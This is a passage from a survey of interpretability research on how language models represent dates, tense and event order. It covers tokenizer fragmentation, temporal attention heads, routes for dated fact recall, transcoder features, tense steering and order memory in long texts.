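GPT-4o-mini answered questions about a passage more accurately when dates had separators, getting 71% right with DD/MM/YYYY and 61% without the slashes. Across six models and six formats, accuracy correlated at −0.42 with how much the tokenizer fragmented the dates. Accuracy also varied by period, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 71% on dates between 2010 and 2025 and 58% on later ones. Tokenizers split some of the less common years more heavily, but models have also read less about those years, so fragmentation may not explain the difference.

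Models can reassemble the fragments. In the 2025 study, Bhatia and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5 models to tell whether two differently written dates were the same, and looked for the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy. For dates before 2010, this was layer 12 in the 0.5B model and layer 4 in the 7B model. They conclude that larger models recover dates at earlier layers. The trend is much less clear for dates from 2010 to 2025. The probe never reached 80% in the 0.5B model, and it reached 80% at layers 16, 21 and 17 in the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models.

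### Five languages and three calendars

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) test whether fragmentation or the internal arrangement of dates matters more. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. The questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the relation between an event and a date. Each question appears in four date formats in each of the five languages, which makes 15,000 items. One of the formats is a formal phrase in English and German, a traditional lunar calendar date in Chinese, and an Islamic Hijri calendar date in Arabic and Hausa.

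Their measure of fragmentation is

F = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × lost separator + 0.1 × extra tokens + 0.5 × θ

The first two terms are 1 if the fault occurs and 0 otherwise. θ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the actual tokens and the ideal ones. For 20250312, the ideal tokens are "2025", "03" and "12". The actual tokens share only "12" with them, so θ is 1 − 1/3, and F is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.53. Bhatia and colleagues set the weights to match people's ratings of how badly dates had been split.

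In date arithmetic, fragmentation had a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. The correlations were weaker in the other tasks. In questions about events, for example, they were −0.58 for Hausa and −0.29 for Arabic. The proposed explanation for the weak correlation in English is that models have seen enough English fragments to learn how to put them together.

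The amount of splitting cannot fully explain how accurately models answer questions about dates. Gemma 3 breaks the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three pieces, but Llama 3's tokenizer on average fragments ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones, with scores of 0.12 for Hausa and 0.34 for English. Llama 2 hardly fragments Arabic dates, with a score of 0.06, but the 7B model answered only 16% of the Arabic questions correctly, while Gemma 3 4B answered 57% correctly with a score of 0.39. Badly split formats are often rare too, and rarity could lower accuracy by itself.

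Calendars add to this difficulty. Llama 3's score rises from 0.16 for ordinary Chinese dates to 0.60 for lunar ones, but barely changes between ordinary and Hijri dates in Arabic. The reported accuracies combine all the calendars within a language, so they do not show how much a change of calendar lowers accuracy. The Hausa format is unclear because the paper's examples use Hijri years, while its appendix describes Islamic month names with Gregorian years, a combination neither calendar uses.

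For the internal arrangement, Bhatia and colleagues averaged the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over different prompts, with dates in three formats: 2023-07-03, a version with local separators such as 03/07/2023, and one with the month written out. They measured the step from one year to the next,

s_y = h_(y+1) − h_y

and took the average step as the direction of time. Their main measure, linearity, is the R² of a linear probe for the year, month or day. In the later middle layers of a Qwen 3 model, the years formed nearly straight paths in English, German and Chinese, but not in Hausa. This is compatible with the curves found over longer periods, since a short stretch of a curve can look straight.

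Across models, linearity correlated with accuracy at 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models also separated Arabic and Hausa from the other three languages. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126 per standard deviation. In English, Chinese and German, linearity was stronger, at 0.087, and fragmentation had almost no effect. The year usually mattered more than the month or day.

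The evidence is thinner than the 285,000 answers suggest, because linearity has only one value per model and language, or at most 95 in total. The probes may also overfit, since there are only 35 years per language and the paper describes neither a penalty for the regression nor a separate test set. Qwen 3 14B answered only 10% of the Chinese questions correctly, while the smaller 4B model answered 57% correctly, which suggests that some scores reflect trouble with the required answer format as well as with dates.

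## How a date in the prompt selects the fact that held then

"In 1999, the president of South Korea was" should continue with Kim Dae-jung, and the same sentence with 2009 should continue with Lee Myung-bak. A model that gets both right must store more than one answer to the same question and use the year to choose between them. Directions that encode the two men's birth years would not help, because the answer depends on when each man held office.

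Most research on how models recall facts has assumed that each question has a single answer. In the usual account, the model adds facts about the subject to the activation at the subject's name, and attention later extracts the relevant fact at the end of the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) starts from this account. The year could affect either step.

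### Temporal heads

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work side by side. At a given position, one head adds

Σ_j α_j W_O v_j

to the residual stream, where α_j is the head's attention weight on token j, v_j is a vector it computes from that token, and W_O is a fixed matrix. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for heads that matter only when a fact depends on a date. They treated the model as a graph in which heads and MLPs pass their outputs to later heads and MLPs, and scored each connection e by how much the correct answer depends on it:

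S(e) = log p(answer, full model) − log p(answer, without e)

They estimated these scores with a gradient-based method that contrasts prompts for different years, and kept the connections that scored above 0.1. These connections form a circuit, a small part of the model that should reproduce its answer. They built circuits for facts about 1999, 2004 and 2009, such as athletes' teams and countries' presidents, and for facts without a date, such as the colour inside a fruit.

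In Llama-2-7B-chat, head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18 appeared in almost all the dated circuits and none of the undated ones. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini each had one such head. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads. But the circuits were far from complete. The dated circuits in Llama 2 averaged 55 on a scale where 100 means a circuit performs as well as the full model. Under the scale's formula, a circuit with that score typically loses about 60% of the full model's performance.

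Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the heads' output to zero. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for dated and undated facts. For dated facts, this is the correct answer's share among the answers for all the years in the range. TriviaQA is a general quiz, scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA |
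|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The loss is specific to dated facts, but its size varies widely between categories. Phi-3's drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, where the probability of the correct answer fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, its average falls by only 0.7 points. In Llama 2, nearly half of the drop comes from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year. For presidents, the probability fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, so the model still usually selected the right one without its temporal heads. Some categories had little room to fall, such as GDP, where Llama 2 started at 10.4% and guessing among eleven yearly figures would give about 9%.

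The heads also responded to a year described by an event. When Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the temporal heads still appeared in the circuits, though sometimes below the usual threshold. They did not appear for facts about Roman numerals or the number of sides of a shape, so the presence of numbers alone does not explain their response.

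Finally, Park and colleagues used temporal heads to correct wrong answers. They recorded a head's value vector at the date in prompts that the model answered correctly, averaged these vectors, and added one, three or six times the average at the date in a prompt that the model got wrong. In Llama 2, this changed the model's answer for the president of Russia in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. A temporal head corrected the most answers in both Llama 2 (head 3 in layer 18) and Qwen1.5, but the method had almost no effect in Phi-3. The prompt already contained the right year, so these edits show that strengthening the signal can help, but not that the head's value is enough to switch the model from one year to another.

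### From the year to the answer by two routes

Park and colleagues also traced a few examples in Llama 2 and concluded that the year mainly becomes part of the subject's representation, as if "Lionel Messi in 1999" were a separate entity. Niwa and colleagues tested this idea much more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on reasoning. They found that the year also reaches the answer without passing through the subject.

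The prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which the model should complete with Real Madrid. A second run changes only the year, for example to 2020, which makes the correct answer Juventus. The experiment uses only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly.

They first blocked attention to the year, nine layers at a time. Blocking it at the name in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer, and so did blocking it at the last token of the prompt from the middle layers onward. Blocking it at the words in between had little effect.

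Next, they took the activation at the name's last token in the 2010 run and patched it into the 2020 run. In pairs like this one, the patch raised the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the 2010 answer and lowered that of the 2020 answer. The logits of answers for other years hardly changed. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

Most of what the year changes at the name is specific to the person named, rather than a general signal for 2010 that is the same for everyone. Niwa and colleagues estimated the general signal from the average difference between the two years in other subjects' activations, and added it to the name in the 2020 run. They also blocked all attention to the written year. In Llama, the general signal recovered 8% of the difference between the runs, while patching in the real 2010 activation recovered 37%. In the other models, too, the general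 signal had at most about a quarter of the real activation's effect.

The relation in the prompt, such as "played for", then affects which attention heads take information from the name. In one test, Niwa and colleagues replaced "played for" with "was attending", and in another they changed the year. In every layer, changing the relation altered each head's share of the attention to the name far more than changing the year did.

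To see whether this matters for the answer, they ranked heads by how much more their attention to the name changed with the relation than with the year. They selected the top 10% and removed only what those heads carry from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. They tested the heads on facts that they had not used for the selection. The model's top answer, originally correct, changed in this share of prompts:

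| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Llama | 63% |
| Qwen | 52% |
| Ministral | 52% |
| DeepSeek | 67% |

Removing the same kind of contribution from heads whose attention to the name varied mainly with the year flipped only 2% to 5% of the answers, against 8% to 12% for comparable random heads. The high flip rates show that the answers depend on what these heads take from the name, but that includes who the person is as well as the year, so the patching experiment is better evidence about time.

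For the direct route, Niwa and colleagues took the part of the attention output that comes from the year to the last token, and added the difference between the 2010 and 2020 runs to the 2020 run. They measured the effect by the lead L of the 2010 answer's logit over the 2020 answer's:

R = (L_after − L_2020) / (L_2010 − L_2020)

If L is 3 in the 2010 run and −2 in the 2020 run, and the intervention raises the 2020 value to 0, then R is 2/5, or 0.4.

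Across the four models, the part of R that depended on the last token's MLPs was between 0.37 and 0.49. When Niwa and colleagues held those MLPs at their 2020 outputs, R was at most 0.01. So the information that the last token receives from the year favours Real Madrid over Juventus only after MLPs in the upper layers transform it.

### How the routes combine

Niwa and colleagues then let only the name, only the last token, both or neither attend to the year. If the routes work in parallel, the gains in the correct answer's lead from each route alone should add up to the gain from both:

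G_subject + G_direct = G_both

The sum was within 5% of G_both in three models and 7% below it in DeepSeek. Weakening the subject route did not make the direct route stronger. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, and the remainder required other tokens to attend to the year.

Among prompts where at least one route helped, both helped in 73% to 82%. With a stricter threshold for a helpful contribution, the range was 42% to 66%. The subject route's share of the combined gain also depended on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for political offices and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. Niwa and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it appeared in all four models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

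The subject route also depends on word order. In "Who was the president of South Korea in 2009?", the year comes after the country, so the activation at "Korea" cannot contain information about the year. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that begin with the year.

### Whether the subject's representation contains the year

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead looks up the subject without regard to time, and applies the date later. They added noise to either the subject's name or the date in 500 prompts, then restored one activation at a time. With noise in the name, restoring the layer-4 MLP output at the name's last token raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.549. With noise in the date, restoring the early MLP outputs at the name's last token had a negligible effect, while restoring the layer-10 attention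 output at the end of the prompt raised the probability by 0.356. Changing the date also had little effect on the activation at the name in layers 4 to 8, where the cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.97.

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 can still encode different dates. If they have equal length, they differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.97), or about 24% of that length, and patching transfers the whole difference. Niwa and colleagues also found the strongest effect in the middle layers, while Huang and colleagues base their claim on earlier ones. The subject's early representation may therefore be mostly independent of time, with the year making a small but important difference that grows in later layers.

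Huang and colleagues show that later layers can select by date even when the subject's representation is the same for both dates. They wrote a single new vector into the model at the subject, optimised to give the new answer with a recent date and the old answer with an earlier one. The edited model scored 74 out of 100 on their measure of consistency across dates. Blocking the flow of date information in layers 2 to 8 cut the score to 23, but blocking it in layers 9 to 15 or in later layers did not lower the score, even though their tracing had found the strongest flow around layers 10 to 15. A component can evidently carry a lot of information about the date without being necessary, so any map based on restoration alone calls for caution.

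A general signal for a year can also change the answer if later layers can combine it with the subject. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) ran text such as "2022" through Llama-2 models, scaled the resulting activations and added them to those for a question with no year. When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7B model's top answer was Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the activations for 2022 added, its top answer was his successor, Fumio Kishida. This result is compatible with the weak effect of the general signal in Niwa and colleagues' test, because they changed only the name's activation and blocked all attention to the year.

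### Temporal features inside MLPs

The direct route depends on MLPs, but their individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to imitate an MLP while keeping most of its own units inactive. From the MLP's input x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and ŷ should match the MLP's output. Each entry of f is a feature, which is often easier to describe than a neuron. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder stands in for a step of the calculation.

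Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, applied transcoders to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. They recorded the direct effects between features in a matrix A and summed the effects along paths of every length:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They then compared the features that were influential at the year in prompts about 2020 to 2024. In Gemma, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 appeared in every prompt, including one for years that begin with 20. About 40 features appeared consistently for each year. Some of these, such as a layer-7 feature for the coronavirus pandemic, also responded to events and people of the period.

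General and year-specific features overlap in layers 4 to 7, and the transcoder study infers from this that the model computes them in parallel. The overlap is weak evidence, because a general feature in layer 4 could still feed a year-specific one in layer 5. The study's formulas also count a feature common to all prompts as common to each year, which may account for some of the overlap. A better test would remove the general features and check whether the year-specific ones still activate.

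When Govindan and colleagues inverted the 31 general features in Gemma, the score for questions about 2020 fell from 0.91 to 0.38. This is lower than the 0.51 for questions without a year, so the model did not simply fall back on the answer it gives when no year is specified. Inverting 31 arbitrary features lowered the score only to 0.74. The general features also mattered when the year came at the end of the question, where the subject route is not available.

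Only Gemma provides good evidence that the general features are specific to time. In Qwen3-4B, the score for 2020 fell from 0.90 to 0.40 with the general features and to 0.48 with the control features. Inverting the general features also lowered Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems from 0.52 to 0.31. In Llama 3.2 1B, the control features lowered the score more than the temporal features did, to nearly zero.

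Amplifying year-specific features was less effective than removing general ones. For questions that asked for the most recent answer, amplifying Gemma's features for 2020 raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question contained the year. Govindan and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because wording such as "recently" still pulled the model towards another date, and because they had not adjusted the attention heads that use the features.

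### A few heads or a spread-out computation

Park and colleagues argue that recall of dated facts is concentrated in specialised "temporal heads". Their ablations suggest a more modest role, since Llama 2 still gave the correct president a probability of 75.6% without these heads. The transcoder study repeated their search and found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma 2 2B, but none that stood out in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. If models generally relied on such heads, they should have been easier to find, although the search may work poorly on newer designs.

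The evidence favours a computation spread over many heads, MLPs and layers, in which a few heads contribute more than most. Temporal heads could still be part of either route, because both need attention to carry the year to another token. Removing these heads while restricting which tokens can attend to the year would help to show which route they belong to. If the heads in Llama 2 carry the year directly to the last token, removing them should reduce the year's effect when only the last token can attend to the year, and make little difference when only the name can attend to it.

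## Tense and the order of events within a text

Many texts show when things happened without giving a date, through verb forms, words such as "tomorrow" and "before", and the order of the sentences. These clues can conflict, so evidence that a language model represents one of them does not show that it represents the others.

### Tense, time and two kinds of order

Tense is a matter of verb form, and the form does not always match the time that a sentence refers to.

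| Sentence | Tense | Time referred to |
|---|---|---|
| "The train left yesterday." | Past | Past |
| "The train leaves tomorrow." | Present | Future |
| "In 1815 Napoleon escapes from Elba." | Present | Past |

English speakers use the present tense for timetables and other fixed plans. The sentence about Napoleon is in the historical present, which is common in history writing and plot summaries. A model that recognised only tense would place both the train's departure and Napoleon's escape in the present.

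In "Before she left, she locked the door", both verbs are in the past tense, but the sentence mentions the leaving first even though the locking happened first. *NAREOR* (2021), a study of how to retell short stories in a new order, calls the order in which a text presents events the narrative order, and the order in which they happened the story order.

Mentioning events in a different order often requires changing a verb's form. "She packed. She left." becomes "She left. She had packed." In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained such forms with three times: the time of speech S, the time of the event E, and a reference time R from which the speaker views the event. In "She packed", E and R coincide and both come before S. In "She had packed", E comes before R, here the time she left, and R comes before S.

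Verbs of speech and memory also put the later event first. In "He remembered that it had rained", the rain came before the remembering. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) has an annotation rule for such cases. Its annotators also choose "too hard to tell" when they could only guess the order from the events' positions in the text. Without a rule like this, the labels would partly reflect the order in which events are mentioned, and a probe trained on them could learn that order instead of the order in which the events happened.

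### Directions for tense and aspect

Aspect describes whether an event is complete, ongoing or repeated. English has four aspects: simple ("she drove"), progressive ("she was driving"), perfect ("she had driven") and perfect progressive ("she had been driving"). Each can occur in the past, present or future, which makes twelve combinations.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, looked for representations of tense and aspect in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 1,543 English sentences, each with only one combination of tense and aspect, and used GPT-4o to write examples of the rarer forms. In each layer, they summed the activations of all N tokens in a sentence, divided by √N, and trained linear classifiers on the result. They tested the classifiers on 281 other sentences.

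The table gives F1 scores for the best layer. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Tense | Aspect | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The classifiers for tense and aspect already scored above 0.9 on the models' input vectors, before any layer had processed the context. At that stage, the sum over tokens records only which tokens occur in the sentence. Words such as "was", "will" and "been" are apparently enough to identify most of the forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representations go beyond surface patterns, but these scores support that only weakly. Later layers improved the results, especially for the combinations.

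To find directions, Klerings and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. For each value w, such as past tense, they took the average activation m_w of the sentences with that value and the covariance matrix C_w of those sentences. The direction is

d_w = C_w⁺ m_w / ‖C_w⁺ m_w‖

where C_w⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of 1/C_w. It gives less weight to dimensions in which past-tense sentences differ a lot from one another, for instance because of their topics. The formula handles each value separately, so it does not force past, present and future onto one line.

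In plots along these directions, the test sentences formed three clusters for tense and four for aspect. Klerings and colleagues then compared the difference between the future and past directions with the difference between the progressive and perfect directions. The cosine similarity was 0.02, so tense and aspect are almost at right angles. This fits the grammar, in which any tense can go with any aspect. However, two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in absolute value. The finding therefore shows that the model does not mix the two properties, but it is not evidence that the model has arranged them in a special way.

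### Steering the tense of a whole sentence

Klerings and colleagues also tested whether these directions change what the models write. They added a multiple of a direction to the last token's activation in one layer, and repeated this for every new token. An output counted as a success if a classifier found the intended tense or aspect in it, it had a verb, and it did not repeat itself excessively.

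When the prompt asked for any sentence, steering tense succeeded in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Steering aspect was harder, with success rates of 66% and 51%. The rates fell when the prompt contained examples of a task, such as repeating a sentence word for word, because the steering then had to counteract the examples. On these tasks, success ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues searched over layers and steering strengths, and all these figures come from the most successful setting.

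Llama needed steering multipliers of 5 to 25 and Qwen needed 100 to 250, probably because Qwen's activations are larger. The effect also depended on which tokens were steered. In one example, where the model was repeating "It is snowing", steering just before it produced the verb gave "It was snowing", while steering throughout the output gave a sentence that began "It was a day". Steering the verb in the prompt had an effect when applied to all its tokens, but not when applied only to the last one.

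Steering often changed the topic as well. Llama's unsteered sentences were about a sunset, the sun in the sky and a company policy on background checks. Steering towards the present tense turned all three into self-introductions by a 25-year-old, and steering towards the future turned two into announcements of a new school policy. Klerings and colleagues measured this drift with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts. Similarity to the unsteered output averaged 0.56 for freely written sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for changing a sentence's tense or aspect. The steering directions may encode some of the subject matter that usually goes with a tense, or the new verb form may make a different sentence more likely.

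The study does not establish whether the directions encode tense or time. Each of its sentences has a single tense-aspect form, and Klerings and colleagues did not study adverbs such as "yesterday". One output steered towards the future, "I'm going to the store to buy some milk", has a present-tense verb but can describe a plan. A direct test would apply the classifier to "The train leaves tomorrow" and "The train leaves every morning". Both have the same verb form, so if the classifier separates them, it is using more than the verb. Which tense a model is more likely to use after a given year is a separate question, and the answer depends on the year the model treats as the present.

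### Where something stands in the text

Several studies from 2026 examine how models track order within a context. Most concern position in the text, though they describe it in terms of time or memory.

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, then showed them two 50-word passages from the novel and asked which had appeared earlier. They put the same kind of question to 97 people who had finished the book within the previous 30 days. Both people and models scored close to chance when the passages were near each other and did better when they were far apart. Both models reached at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart.

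In a detective novel, the passage that reveals how the crime took place comes near the end but describes much earlier events. The correct answer in this experiment follows the order on the page. Pink and colleagues also shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, and accuracy hardly changed. This confirmed that the models did not need the plot, and it makes it unlikely that they were relying on a memorised copy of the book.

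To find the source of this ability, Pink and colleagues averaged each attention head's value vectors over a passage when it first appeared in the text, and averaged the head's output over the same passage when it appeared again in the question. They then looked for a direction that put the passages in order in both sets of averages. To keep the plot from influencing the direction, they fitted it to a document of 60,000 random nouns, and tested it on shuffled versions of the novel and a House of Commons transcript.

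Many heads had position information on the first reading, but one head in each model stood out when the passage appeared again: head 11 in layer 8 of the 8B model (L8H11) and head 21 in layer 14 of the 70B model (L14H21). On average, 64% of L8H11's attention from the repeated passage goes to the original, and 39% of L14H21's does. Each head can therefore retrieve the position code from where the passage first appeared. Pink and colleagues call this temporal context reinstatement, after a similar idea in human memory research.

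They tested it by ablating this direction in the head's output, only at the repeated passages. This lowered accuracy by 10% to 15% in both models, to near chance. In the 8B model, they tried the same with every head and found that only L8H11 was necessary. Multiplying that head's output along the direction by 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. They tested only 180 of the 70B model's 5,120 heads, so the claim that it depends on a single head is less secure. Smaller experiments found a similar head in Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

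The code does not come directly from rotary position encoding, these models' built-in way of accounting for the distance between tokens. With that encoding switched off, L8H11 still put passages in order along a similar direction (cosine 0.69). An untrained model showed little such order, so the model probably learns the code in training.

### Counting facts instead of tokens

In a short list, position can mean which item something is, rather than how far into the text it comes. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied lists such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." and recorded the activation h at the end of a question about one of the people. The ordinal vector is the average change, over many lists, when the question switches from one fact to another:

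v = average of h(question about fact 2) − h(question about fact 1)

If h mainly encoded the person's name, the change would differ between lists with different names. If it encodes the fact's order of mention, the change should be the same for new names and reverse when the same two facts swap places. Adding v to a question about Petra should also make the model answer with Freya's food. The table shows how well these predictions held. The last two rows use lists of four facts, so the model has three wrong items to choose from.

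| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with v for new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine after the facts swap places | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Adding v selects the intended fact | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Activation from another list selects the fact at its position | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |

Random directions of the same length selected the intended fact in at most 0.01% of cases. In the last row, Zhou replaced the whole activation with one taken from a run with a different list and a question about a different position. The models usually answered with a food from their own list, so the activation mostly encoded the position to look up rather than the food at that position.

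The activation reflects the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about texts like this, the activation was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third in at least 96% of cases in each model.

This way of selecting facts is less reliable outside simple lists. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, adding the vector worked in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama. In longer lists, the first fact was the easiest to select, and in Qwen adding the vector selected it in 82% to 95% of cases. The averages for later facts are closer together, which may make those facts easier to confuse.

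Zhou also tracked how this code developed in OLMo 2 7B during training. After 5 billion tokens, switching the question from one person to another changed the activation in nearly the same way whichever fact came first (the cosine between the two changes was 0.98). By 42 billion tokens the cosine was −0.61, so the model had switched from encoding the person's name to encoding the order of mention. At that point it could still answer only about half the questions.

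None of this concerns time in a story, because the facts have no order apart from the one in which the text lists them. "Petra eats the buckwheat" does not describe an event before Freya's meal.

### Time since the last change

Models also represent how long ago something changed in a text. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. They then trained decoders to predict how many sentences had passed since each kind of change. Each count had three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Across ten models, accuracy was 84% to 96% for language and 40% to 53% for topic, so the topic signal is much weaker.

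The two counters are largely separate. For each one, Zhang and Marin-Llobet found the plane through the average activations for its three values, removed that plane from the activations, and trained a new decoder on what remained:

| Counter | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

The planes still overlap. The smallest angle between them averages 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes, and each plane contains some information about the other's counter.

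It is less clear that the models use these counters. Their predictions of whether English or German comes next depended on the document's pattern of switches, not just on the time since the last one. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then moved activations from the average for one count to the average for another, such as from one sentence since a switch to two. The decoder gave the new count in 94% of cases, but the move had no consistent effect on the models' predictions. It had more effect than an equally large move in the topic plane in only five of the ten models. The models may get the pattern of switches from elsewhere. The counters also measure recency in the text rather than in the events described, since a sentence about last week and one about ancient Rome would each advance them by one.

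### From the order of sounds to "before" and "after"

In audio, the order of events can differ from the order of the words in a question about them. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, studied AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, three open models that accept sound and text. They made pairs of ten-second recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders, such as footsteps followed by a vacuum cleaner and the reverse. They asked the models the same question about both recordings, which was whether one sound occurs before or after the other.

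They replaced some activations from one recording with those from its partner and measured how far the answer moved:

S = (p_original − p_swapped) / (p_original − p_partner)

Each p is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original recording. If p is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the partner and 0.3 after the swap, then S is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In early layers, swapping the activations for the audio had a strong effect. In middle layers, swapping only the activations at the names of the two sounds moved the answer substantially. In late layers, the final token had more influence than any other single token.

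The question always names the same sound first, so the order of the names in the text cannot explain the change. The activations at those names must contain something about the order of the sounds in the recording. To find it, Primus and Widmer subtracted the average for each type of sound from the activations at its name, then averaged the results for each 2.5-second stretch of a recording. These averages lay along a curve from early to late. The curve fits a sound's relative position in the recording better than its time in seconds, with an R² of 0.43 to 0.53 compared with 0.19 to 0.31.

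Moving a sound's activation along the curve changed the models' judgements on real recordings. Primus and Widmer moved the activation towards the end of the recording when a model had said "before", and towards the start when it had said "after". The answer flipped in 82% of cases in AF-Next, 84% in MOSS-Audio and 71% in Qwen3-Omni. But the same change did not reliably move the start time a model gave in seconds. The code is also coarse, since a small neural network could predict the middle of a sound in a 30-second recording only with an average error of about 3.5 to 4 seconds, roughly half the error of always guessing 15 seconds. The models probably use some other information for exact times.

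This is time in the recording, which is closer to the order in which events happen than anything in the text-only studies. But a simple recording presents sounds in the order they occur, so a sound's position in the input still matches its time in the scene. The two would differ in a radio play with a flashback.

### Separating the two orders inside one model

There seems to be no published study that separates order of mention from order of happening within the activations of a single language model. Simple sentences would be enough to start:

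| Sentence | Mentioned first | Happened first |
|---|---|---|
| "She locked the door before she left." | Locking | Locking |
| "Before she left, she locked the door." | Leaving | Locking |
| "She locked the door after she left." | Locking | Leaving |
| "After she left, she locked the door." | Leaving | Leaving |

In these four sentences, a probe could identify which event happened first by detecting "before" or "after". The set therefore also needs versions with the events swapped, such as "She left before she locked the door". A probe trained on some verbs should then work on others.

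Interventions would be more informative about whether a model has separate codes for the order in which events happen and the order in which the text mentions them. If it does, changing the code for order of happening should change its answer to "Which did she do first?" but not to "Which does the sentence mention first?", and changing the code for order of mention should do the opposite. If one change always affects both answers, the model may be deriving the chronology from the events' positions in the text, or the intervention may be too crude.

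### Errors about what came first

Models' answers provide indirect evidence about how well they keep the two orders apart. Some of the best-known errors have other causes, though.

In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues asked models from 2023 and earlier whether one event in a passage came before another, then asked the same question with "after". A consistent model answers yes to one question and no to the other. The table shows results for 224 such pairs, with no worked examples in the prompt.

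| Model | Both answers right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 38.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.6% | 92.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Even with examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers on 27% of the pairs. The columns add up to nearly 100%, so models rarely gave a consistent but reversed order. A model that answers yes to every question would score 100% in the last column, regardless of how it represents time. The results for the Llama-2 base models therefore look more like a tendency to give the same answer every time than errors about the order of events.

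Qiu and colleagues also asked whether models could learn chronology from the order of sentences. In a set of annotated articles, only 1,866 of 3,333 pairs of events (56%) appeared in the order they happened in. A model that relied only on order of mention would be wrong about the other 44%.

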